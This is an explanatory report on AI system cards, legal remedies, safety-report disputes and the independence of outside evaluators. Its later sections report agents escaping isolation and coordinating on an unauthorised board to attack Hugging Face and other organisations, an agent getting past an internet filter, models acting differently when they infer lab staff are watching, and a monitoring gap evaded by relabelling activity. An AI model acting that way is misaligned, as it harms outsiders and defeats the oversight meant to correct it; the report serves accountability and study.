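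The same kind of argument could apply to GPT-4o. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" with its later admission that it had no release test for sycophancy. Whether the promise was deceptive would depend on how a reasonable consumer would have understood it.

An attorney general can usually bring such a case without finding a consumer who read the promise. A consumer who sues often has to show that she relied on the promise and lost money as a result. That is hard to show with a system card, since fewer than a third of the users in Smith and colleagues' survey had heard of one. It is harder still for someone depicted in a generated image, who probably bought nothing.

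Both groups can complain to an attorney general for free, but the office can decide not to act. It is more likely to pay attention to many complaints about the same product than to one. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Bernard and Hendrix describe eight suits that state attorneys general announced against OpenAI on 14 October. The states filed separately but shared lawyers and large parts of the text, which suggests that even state governments find it easier to take on a developer together.

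Product-liability law lets an injured person claim that a product was defectively designed or lacked an adequate warning. American courts generally allow bystanders to sue as well as buyers, so this law could help people like Adams's family. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Raine broke the terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI could hardly make that argument against someone who had never accepted the terms.

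Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and traditional product liability doesn't cover services. In a case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular features of its design. In February 2026, a California court agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and allege that OpenAI rushed it out without adequate safety tests. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

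People in generated images may have a better claim under privacy law. The Dutch court held that the images of adults violated European data-protection law. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images that she alleges Grok users made of her. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, argues that obviously fictitious material can't breach anyone's privacy. If the British court accepts this argument, people in her position will need other legal grounds.

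Users and other affected people cannot sue a developer for breaching SB 53's disclosure duties, because only California's Attorney General can enforce the penalties. A private plaintiff might still use a false transparency report as evidence in a claim under another law.

No court appears to have relied on a system card to decide any of these cases. The Amsterdam court relied on the companies' letter and Offlimits's video, and the federal judge in the Soelberg case decided only whether two suits overlapped. A card could still help either side at trial. Plaintiffs might cite the GPT-4o card to show that OpenAI foresaw emotional reliance in 2024, and OpenAI might cite the same passage to show that it disclosed the risk.

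### Would a plainer document help?

Most of these remedies come after the harm, but a clearer document might help some people avoid it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long system cards, though important, "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities." One proposal is an AI "nutrition label", a short summary in a standard format that lets people compare products. Twilio, a software company, has designed one called "AI Nutrition Facts". NTIA suggests providing several layers of detail, so that an expert could read more than the label.

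In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil explain when this sort of disclosure works. They call it targeted transparency: the law makes organisations publish standardised facts about particular products or practices for a definite public purpose. People change what they buy or do in response, and companies that notice the change have a reason to improve. This works only if people come across the information while they are deciding, understand it and have an alternative, and if the company can tell why it is losing customers.

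The standard example is restaurant hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades arrived, so illness would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading saw a similar fall. The grades may well have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but the evidence that they made people healthier is now weak.

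In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people face far too many disclosures to read, lack the background to understand many of them, and struggle to apply the rest to an unfamiliar decision. Simplifying the text doesn't solve this, in their view, because the choice remains complicated and a short summary has to leave out things that matter. They think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it is cheap and meets little opposition.

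Few studies have tested AI labels on ordinary readers. Smith and colleagues asked people what they wanted to know, but the answers don't show whether a label would change what people did. Privacy notices are the nearest comparison. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Kelley, Cesca and colleagues gave 764 people different versions of privacy policies and asked them to look things up. Standardised formats, including one modelled on a nutrition label, helped them do this faster and more accurately. But in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed simplified notices to people who were about to answer very personal questions, and the notices hardly affected what people understood or revealed. Both results can be true because a good label helps people who are already looking for an answer, while most people clicking through a notice are trying to get to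 something else.

An AI label would also lack several advantages of a restaurant grade. A county inspector awards the grade, but the developer would presumably fill in its own label unless a law required otherwise. A restaurant's hygiene risk is much the same for everyone who eats there, but a chatbot that is harmless for someone writing a spreadsheet may be bad for a lonely teenager. Developers also change their models often, so a label issued with GPT-4o in 2024 would have been wrong about the April 2025 version, which flattered users.

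Suppose a label read, "In simulated long conversations, about 4 in 100 replies broke our policy on emotional dependence." Most adults could understand that, and a parent who saw it while setting up a child's account might use it. But the parent could compare it with a rival's label only if both companies used the same conversations and the same policy, which they currently don't. A narrow label like this seems worth trying if it is based on a common test and shown where people choose a tool. It would do almost nothing for people depicted in Grok's images, because someone else chooses the tool.

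### How could someone dispute a result?

EvalCards (Dhar et al.) proposes a complaint form that would let both groups challenge a developer directly. For example, a father who doubted a score for emotional reliance could submit his daughter's conversation, and the developer would have to assess the conversation against its published criteria.

One bad conversation wouldn't refute a score of 96.3%, which already implies some failures, but fifty similar complaints might show that the simulated conversations had missed a common kind of failure. The procedure would therefore be most useful if developers also published how many complaints they received about each claim and what they did in response. Dhar and colleagues don't yet know how well their format would work, and want to test whether readers can find the conditions of an evaluation, recognise unsupported claims and work out how to contest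 them.

A search of the documentation for three models found no structured process for reporting flaws. It found no reporting process for OLMo 2, an open model. The public repository for Alibaba's Qwen3 offered ways to contact its community, but no structured process. Google's guidance for Gemini Flash 2.0 sent people with problems to a developer forum. The sample is small, and none of the models is recent.

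OpenAI's newer documents aren't much better in this respect. A footnote in the GPT-5.5 Instant card directs anyone who needs assistance to OpenAI's website or its general support chat. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding certain flaws in their products, but someone who reports a failed safeguard may not learn whether the published score was right. None of the large developers appears to offer the full procedure that Dhar and colleagues describe. SB 53 already makes developers provide a way to contact them, so requiring them to reply to challenges within a fixed time would be a fairly small addition.

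## What has happened when a safety report was late, incomplete or wrong?

People who consider a system card late or doubtful have mostly gone to journalists, and occasionally to politicians or an attorney general, because nobody has to answer their challenges. In 2025 they complained about broken promises that no authority could enforce. In 2026 SB 53 gave some of these promises legal force. That year, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) also attacked real organisations during their developers' own tests.

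### What the developers had promised

According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google and other leading developers promised at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports would cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

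In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google, OpenAI, xAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, publicly report its capabilities, and explain how governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit, but they were supposed to share those details with their home governments. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments matched steps it had already taken.

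Neither set of promises included a deadline for publishing, and both left each company to decide which of its models were advanced enough to be covered.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, while claiming that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". But TIME later pointed out that Google had just offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

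Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and reported significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

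Four months later, on 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they asked the company to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable;
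- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of the tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had checked Gemini 2.5. However, Google admitted that it had given the Institute the model only after the March release. It also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

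PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because it published nothing about safety for weeks. This is debatable, since the promise was to assess the risks by then, not to publish the results, and Google says it ran its own tests in time. PauseAI's other charge, that Google failed to explain the role of governments, is stronger. Fortune asked in April whether government institutes had tested the model, and Google didn't answer publicly until August, about five months after the release.

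The letter therefore probably got an answer that reporters alone hadn't. It is harder to tell whether it made Google publish later reports more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists a card even for small models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it dates each card by its latest update, which could be later than its first publication.

### GPT-4.1 and the Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and did not plan to publish one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

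This defence fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. It also makes some practical sense, because writing a thorough report on every minor model would take staff away from testing the strongest ones. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better at programming than some of its existing models, and programming skill is relevant to hacking. A model can be behind the frontier overall and still be ahead in an area that matters for safety. California has since replaced this judgement with a training compute threshold, though outsiders usually can't see how much compute a developer used.

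A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, from Tom's Guide, presents the Hub as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously. OpenAI described it as part of a company-wide effort to communicate "more proactively". The timing makes the Tom's Guide explanation plausible, but OpenAI may have started planning the page earlier.

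The Hub's advantage over a system card is that OpenAI can update it after a model's launch. But OpenAI runs the tests and decides which results to share, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* points out. Engadget lists four subjects: false statements, harmful content, jailbreaks and how well a model follows instructions. Sycophancy isn't among them, although OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because of it only weeks before.

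### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), the launch is described as an hour-long demonstration in which Elon Musk and his team never mentioned the episode. They also published no system card, and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed.

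*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was specific. Users had already found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI had published no document warning them of this. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results.

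The missing card also bothered potential customers. Willison, a software developer, wrote that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build applications on Grok.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a date of 20 August, six weeks after the launch, though TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI hadn't released one. It shows why the delay mattered. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% in the version for businesses and 71% in the version for consumers, compared with 22.1% for human experts. The comparison is rough because xAI left out the questions with images. Still, xAI itself concluded that the model's biology skills "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and it had put filters on all its products to stop people using them for weapons.

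The card covers the products available when xAI wrote it. It shows that the filters existed in August, but not whether they were working on 9 July. Publishing the card late therefore left a permanent gap in the record of the first six weeks.

### The first dispute under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. This time it published a system card with the model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as OpenAI's first with High capability in cybersecurity, the level below Critical in the company's Preparedness Framework.

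The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared the card with the Framework and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before the release.

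OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated this interpretation in the system card, and its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the Framework's wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI is right only if the Framework means what OpenAI says it means and the model lacks long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, rejects OpenAI's reading and says the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubts that the model lacks long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks independently.

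The Framework is public, so outsiders can argue about its wording as well as OpenAI can. They are much less able to argue about autonomy, because OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for it and relies on tests of related skills and the judgement of its own staff.

The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. This seems reasonable, because a developer that can settle the meaning of its framework in the same document that announces a new model can adjust a safeguard to suit a product that is ready to launch. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by amending the Framework first, as SB 53 allows, even if explaining its interpretation openly was more honest than applying it without comment.

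California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating, and his office has not announced a finding. The case still shows how compulsory publication can help outsiders challenge a developer. A small group with no access to the model used two public documents to make an allegation precise enough for OpenAI to answer point by point.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

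Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

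On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had published its cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 between April and the first disclosure, so people who read them when they came out lacked important information about how Anthropic's models behaved in tests. This isn't evidence of concealment, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

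Earlier cards had covered parts of this danger. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI warned that giving an agent internet access could lead to leaked passwords, licensing problems, or attacks through malicious instructions on websites. These are mostly risks to the user or the agent, whereas in July the agents harmed an outsider. OpenAI had also judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. That may have been correct, since OpenAI had released stronger models by July, but it means a card can quickly become a poor guide to a developer's current systems.

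The Astra card, published in September, is more informative about agents that ignore limits. In its barrier test, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in far fewer runs than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI fairly cautions that outer safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts, but this is less reassuring after July, when one such safeguard, the isolation around the agents, failed.

A rate per run also says little about large groups of agents. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently had a chance of one in 1,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is

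$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70.$$

If the successful agent could tell the others, as the agents in July could, a very rare failure by one agent might spread to hundreds.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was worse than its predecessor in another respect. In a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported this on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The Institute's result and OpenAI's may well both be right, because OpenAI used ordinary office tasks and the Institute used hacking tasks, at which Astra is much more capable. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would probably have concluded that Astra was better at staying within its limits in general.

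### The official inquiries

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator can demand explanations and publish the answers, but can't fine a company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has more power. It can compel companies to hand over documents, which would let it compare a system card with the results behind it. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason.

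California went further in November and sued OpenAI over the attack. None of these actions has yet produced a public finding that a system card was false. They began after outsiders had been harmed or when officials were already suspicious, so they are a slow way to correct a bad safety report.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the strongest evidence for self-evaluation so far, because OpenAI's own staff found the fault before the public could use the model, and the company gave up a major launch without a regulator ordering it to. An outsider who had to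 wait for the release could not have found the problem in time.

OpenAI had already announced, in August, a two-week pause in some of its training. In September it had also paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

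These decisions came during a summer of break-ins, press coverage and official inquiries, so it's hard to know how much the tests alone influenced them. OpenAI might have released a model with the same results a year earlier, when overreach by an agent would have looked like a minor fault. But even under outside pressure, OpenAI needed the test results to know which model to hold back.

The public also learns less about a shelved model than it would if the model were released. SB 53 requires no transparency report for an unreleased model, so OpenAI doesn't have to publish the results that led it to stop, and outsiders will have to rely largely on press reports.

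### Who produced each consequence

The table includes the wrong HealthBench scores that OpenAI corrected in the Astra card.

| Consequence | Cases | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Press criticism | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 4, GPT-5.3-Codex | Journalists, with civil society, rival researchers and, for Grok 4, a software developer |
| Late publication or fuller disclosure | Google's longer card and named testers; OpenAI's Hub; xAI's card | Probably journalists and other critics; for Google's testers, also parliamentarians |
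| Correction | Astra's HealthBench scores | OpenAI; its change log doesn't show whether an outsider prompted it |
| Inquiry | Hugging Face attack; the FTC's wider investigation | A senator; a federal regulator |
| Lawsuit | Hugging Face attack | California's Attorney General |
| Fine | None announced in these cases | No one so far |
| Paused work | Training and testing at OpenAI and Anthropic | The developers, after their agents had reached outside systems |
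| Withheld release | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its own tests |

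## How independent are the outside evaluators that system cards cite?

Outside evaluators produced some of the most useful findings about 2026 models, including METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests. It's reasonable to trust these findings more than a developer's own, since outside evaluators aren't selling the model. But they usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and some also receive money from the developer.

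*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran only about 166, an average of just over two per card.

The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than random allocation would produce. Foundation money is less worrying than a developer's because a foundation has no model to sell, but if one large foundation changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose much of their income at once.

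These figures measure only quantity, so an hour-long benchmark and a three-week investigation each count as one evaluation. The study also cannot trace money that evaluators and their backers don't disclose.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, distinguishes outside evaluations that check the methods and reasoning behind a developer's claim from those that test the claim by different methods. An evaluator that only checks the developer's work may need less access to the model, but it depends more on what the developer shows it.

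### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent testing. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that retested o3, helped to write it. In its published principles, SecureBio explains how it applies the main conditions:

- It asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safeguards. If the access was inadequate, its public report says so.
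- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports.
- It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding and other conflicts of interest.
- It shows the developer a draft so that the developer can identify confidential business information. The developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

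AEF-1 also states that evaluators should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

The standard allows developers to pay evaluators, but bans pay that depends on results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and refuses money for other assessments. The ban removes the most direct incentive to please a developer, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to do so.

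### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio got four, spread over six calendar days, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

AEF-1 worked well for disclosure. SecureBio stated how much time with the model it had asked for, or at least agreed to, and how much it received, so readers can give the results less weight. SecureBio's rules on methods and redaction also protected its conclusions from OpenAI. But its rules could not give it more time with the model. If Astra had a dangerous ability in an area that SecureBio dropped, SecureBio's report would not show it.

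SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate and a version of the model without safeguards. The version without safeguards found a way to evade certain systems that screen synthetic DNA orders, though a malicious actor would have found it inconvenient to use. This suggests a use for longer tests, because an evaluator is unlikely to discover such a method with a multiple-choice test. The evaluator has to let the model work through long tasks and then have experts judge whether the results would work.

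OpenAI can reasonably argue that the final version of a model may exist only shortly before launch. Four weeks of testing would mean either delaying the launch or giving evaluators an earlier and possibly weaker version. But a developer could share an early version for several weeks and the final one for the last few days.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days to test a model before release and that he expects this to get worse.

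### What evaluators stand to lose

A developer can usually refuse access without giving a reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can turn down a four-day test, but the developer may then release the model with no outside biosecurity test.

METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies" because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and decides its own research methods. Refusing fees makes METR more independent, but it could do much less of its work if developers stopped inviting it.

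Smaller evaluators may be unable to refuse fees from the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many are small enough to become financially dependent on those companies. Government contracts are another source of funding. For example, SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological and nuclear threats more accessible.

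Careers and friendships can also make evaluators less independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. The two groups often know one another and think alike about which AI risks matter. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day might soften a criticism, though this would be hard to prove. Shared views are probably a more common problem, because even honest evaluators may never test for a harm that neither they nor the developer worries about.

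Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to pay more attention to everyday harms and to the businesses that use AI. They work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from that change, but their complaint is consistent with recent system cards.

Developers can also influence which evaluators become well known. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers decide who gets access and which findings to feature in a system card. He thinks they have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage, and that this makes people suspect evaluators of collaborating with developers.

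The choice of what to feature could mislead readers even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose a competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that commissions one evaluation then has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it privately commissions four independent evaluations and cites only the cleanest, its chance of having a clean report to cite is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59.$$

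There is no evidence that developers do this, but requiring them to list every evaluation they commission, whatever its result, would let readers rule it out.

### When an evaluator disagrees

METR has published a conclusion that was unwelcome to a developer, which is good evidence of independence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave METR non-public material and asked for a review. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of Anthropic's argument doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

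METR was more favorable about a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR had seen the unredacted report and also discussed what Anthropic removed from the public version. Discussing redactions is one of the most useful things a confidential reviewer can do, because outside readers can't judge whether a redacted passage matters.

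METR also has a good way of handling changes a developer makes after seeing a review. For the February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers refer to the original. METR (2026) had done the same for the sabotage report in March. A developer can therefore correct its report in response to criticism, but can't hide that the report needed correcting.

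SecureBio guards against a different problem, that of a developer training its next model on the test. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the tasks it shares. It reports only overall scores, so a developer can't work on individual questions. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate.

These practices are much better than those Staufer and colleagues found in earlier evaluation reports, which hardly ever explained how the testers were selected and paid. But they are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes METR's reviews could ask someone else next time. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a reviewer that was prepared to disagree with it.

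### Evaluators at the next desk

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has much the same access to its internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at this.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. For example, the monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool, so an agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. Nobody could have found this vulnerability by reading a system card.

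The other assessment was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which it carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and extended it to six days. Even so, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

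In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk teams. Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

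Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. But Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because an auditor given a million documents may learn no more than one given none. It's difficult to get that access without also getting to know the staff.

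Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the danger. The embedded team's colleagues outside the developer could periodically review the team's findings. Evaluators could publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control and tell readers when a redaction matters. They could also take unresolved concerns to the developer's board, and eventually to a government body.

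Other industries have long had resident inspectors. American regulators station at least two at every nuclear plant and keep a continuous presence at the largest banks. These inspectors may also become friendly with the staff, but they work for the government, so the plant or bank can't replace them with a more agreeable firm. An AI developer can replace its outside evaluators in this way unless a law or contract prevents it.

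Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator adds a potential commercial conflict. In mid-September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm, whose embedded evaluators will have employee-like access. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Claude and Anthropic's other AI tools to other companies. If Accenture's evaluators published a serious criticism of Claude, they could make it harder for their colleagues to promote it. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

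Accenture may be able to keep the two teams apart, and a large firm that earns most of its money elsewhere might depend less on Anthropic than a small non-profit would. But readers will need to know how the separation works before they can give Accenture's findings the same weight as METR's.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can cover anything from a short test to a long investigation. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Many of the authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research.

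- At **AAL-1**, the best of current practice, the auditor examines mainly a particular system. It has to trust much of what the company says and provides.
- At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It still can't exclude a deliberate deception.
- At **AAL-3**, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more fully. A sufficiently determined company might still deceive it.
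- At **AAL-4**, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They say the two higher levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research that would make them feasible.

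AAL-4 is so difficult because, to rule out deception, an auditor has to know that it has seen every relevant model, log and test result, and that nobody has altered them. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their own internal use of computing power. If a company can't fully account for its computing power, an auditor can hardly be sure that the company isn't running an undisclosed model. Tang's proposal to run tests inside sealed parts of a computer would help protect the records of those tests, but wouldn't reveal what happened elsewhere.

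A model's behaviour can also mislead an honest developer and a competent auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes revealed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

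Most outside tests in system cards probably reach AAL-1 at best. METR's three weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as direct access to internal systems, but covered only part of the company's monitoring.

### Publication or confidential audit?

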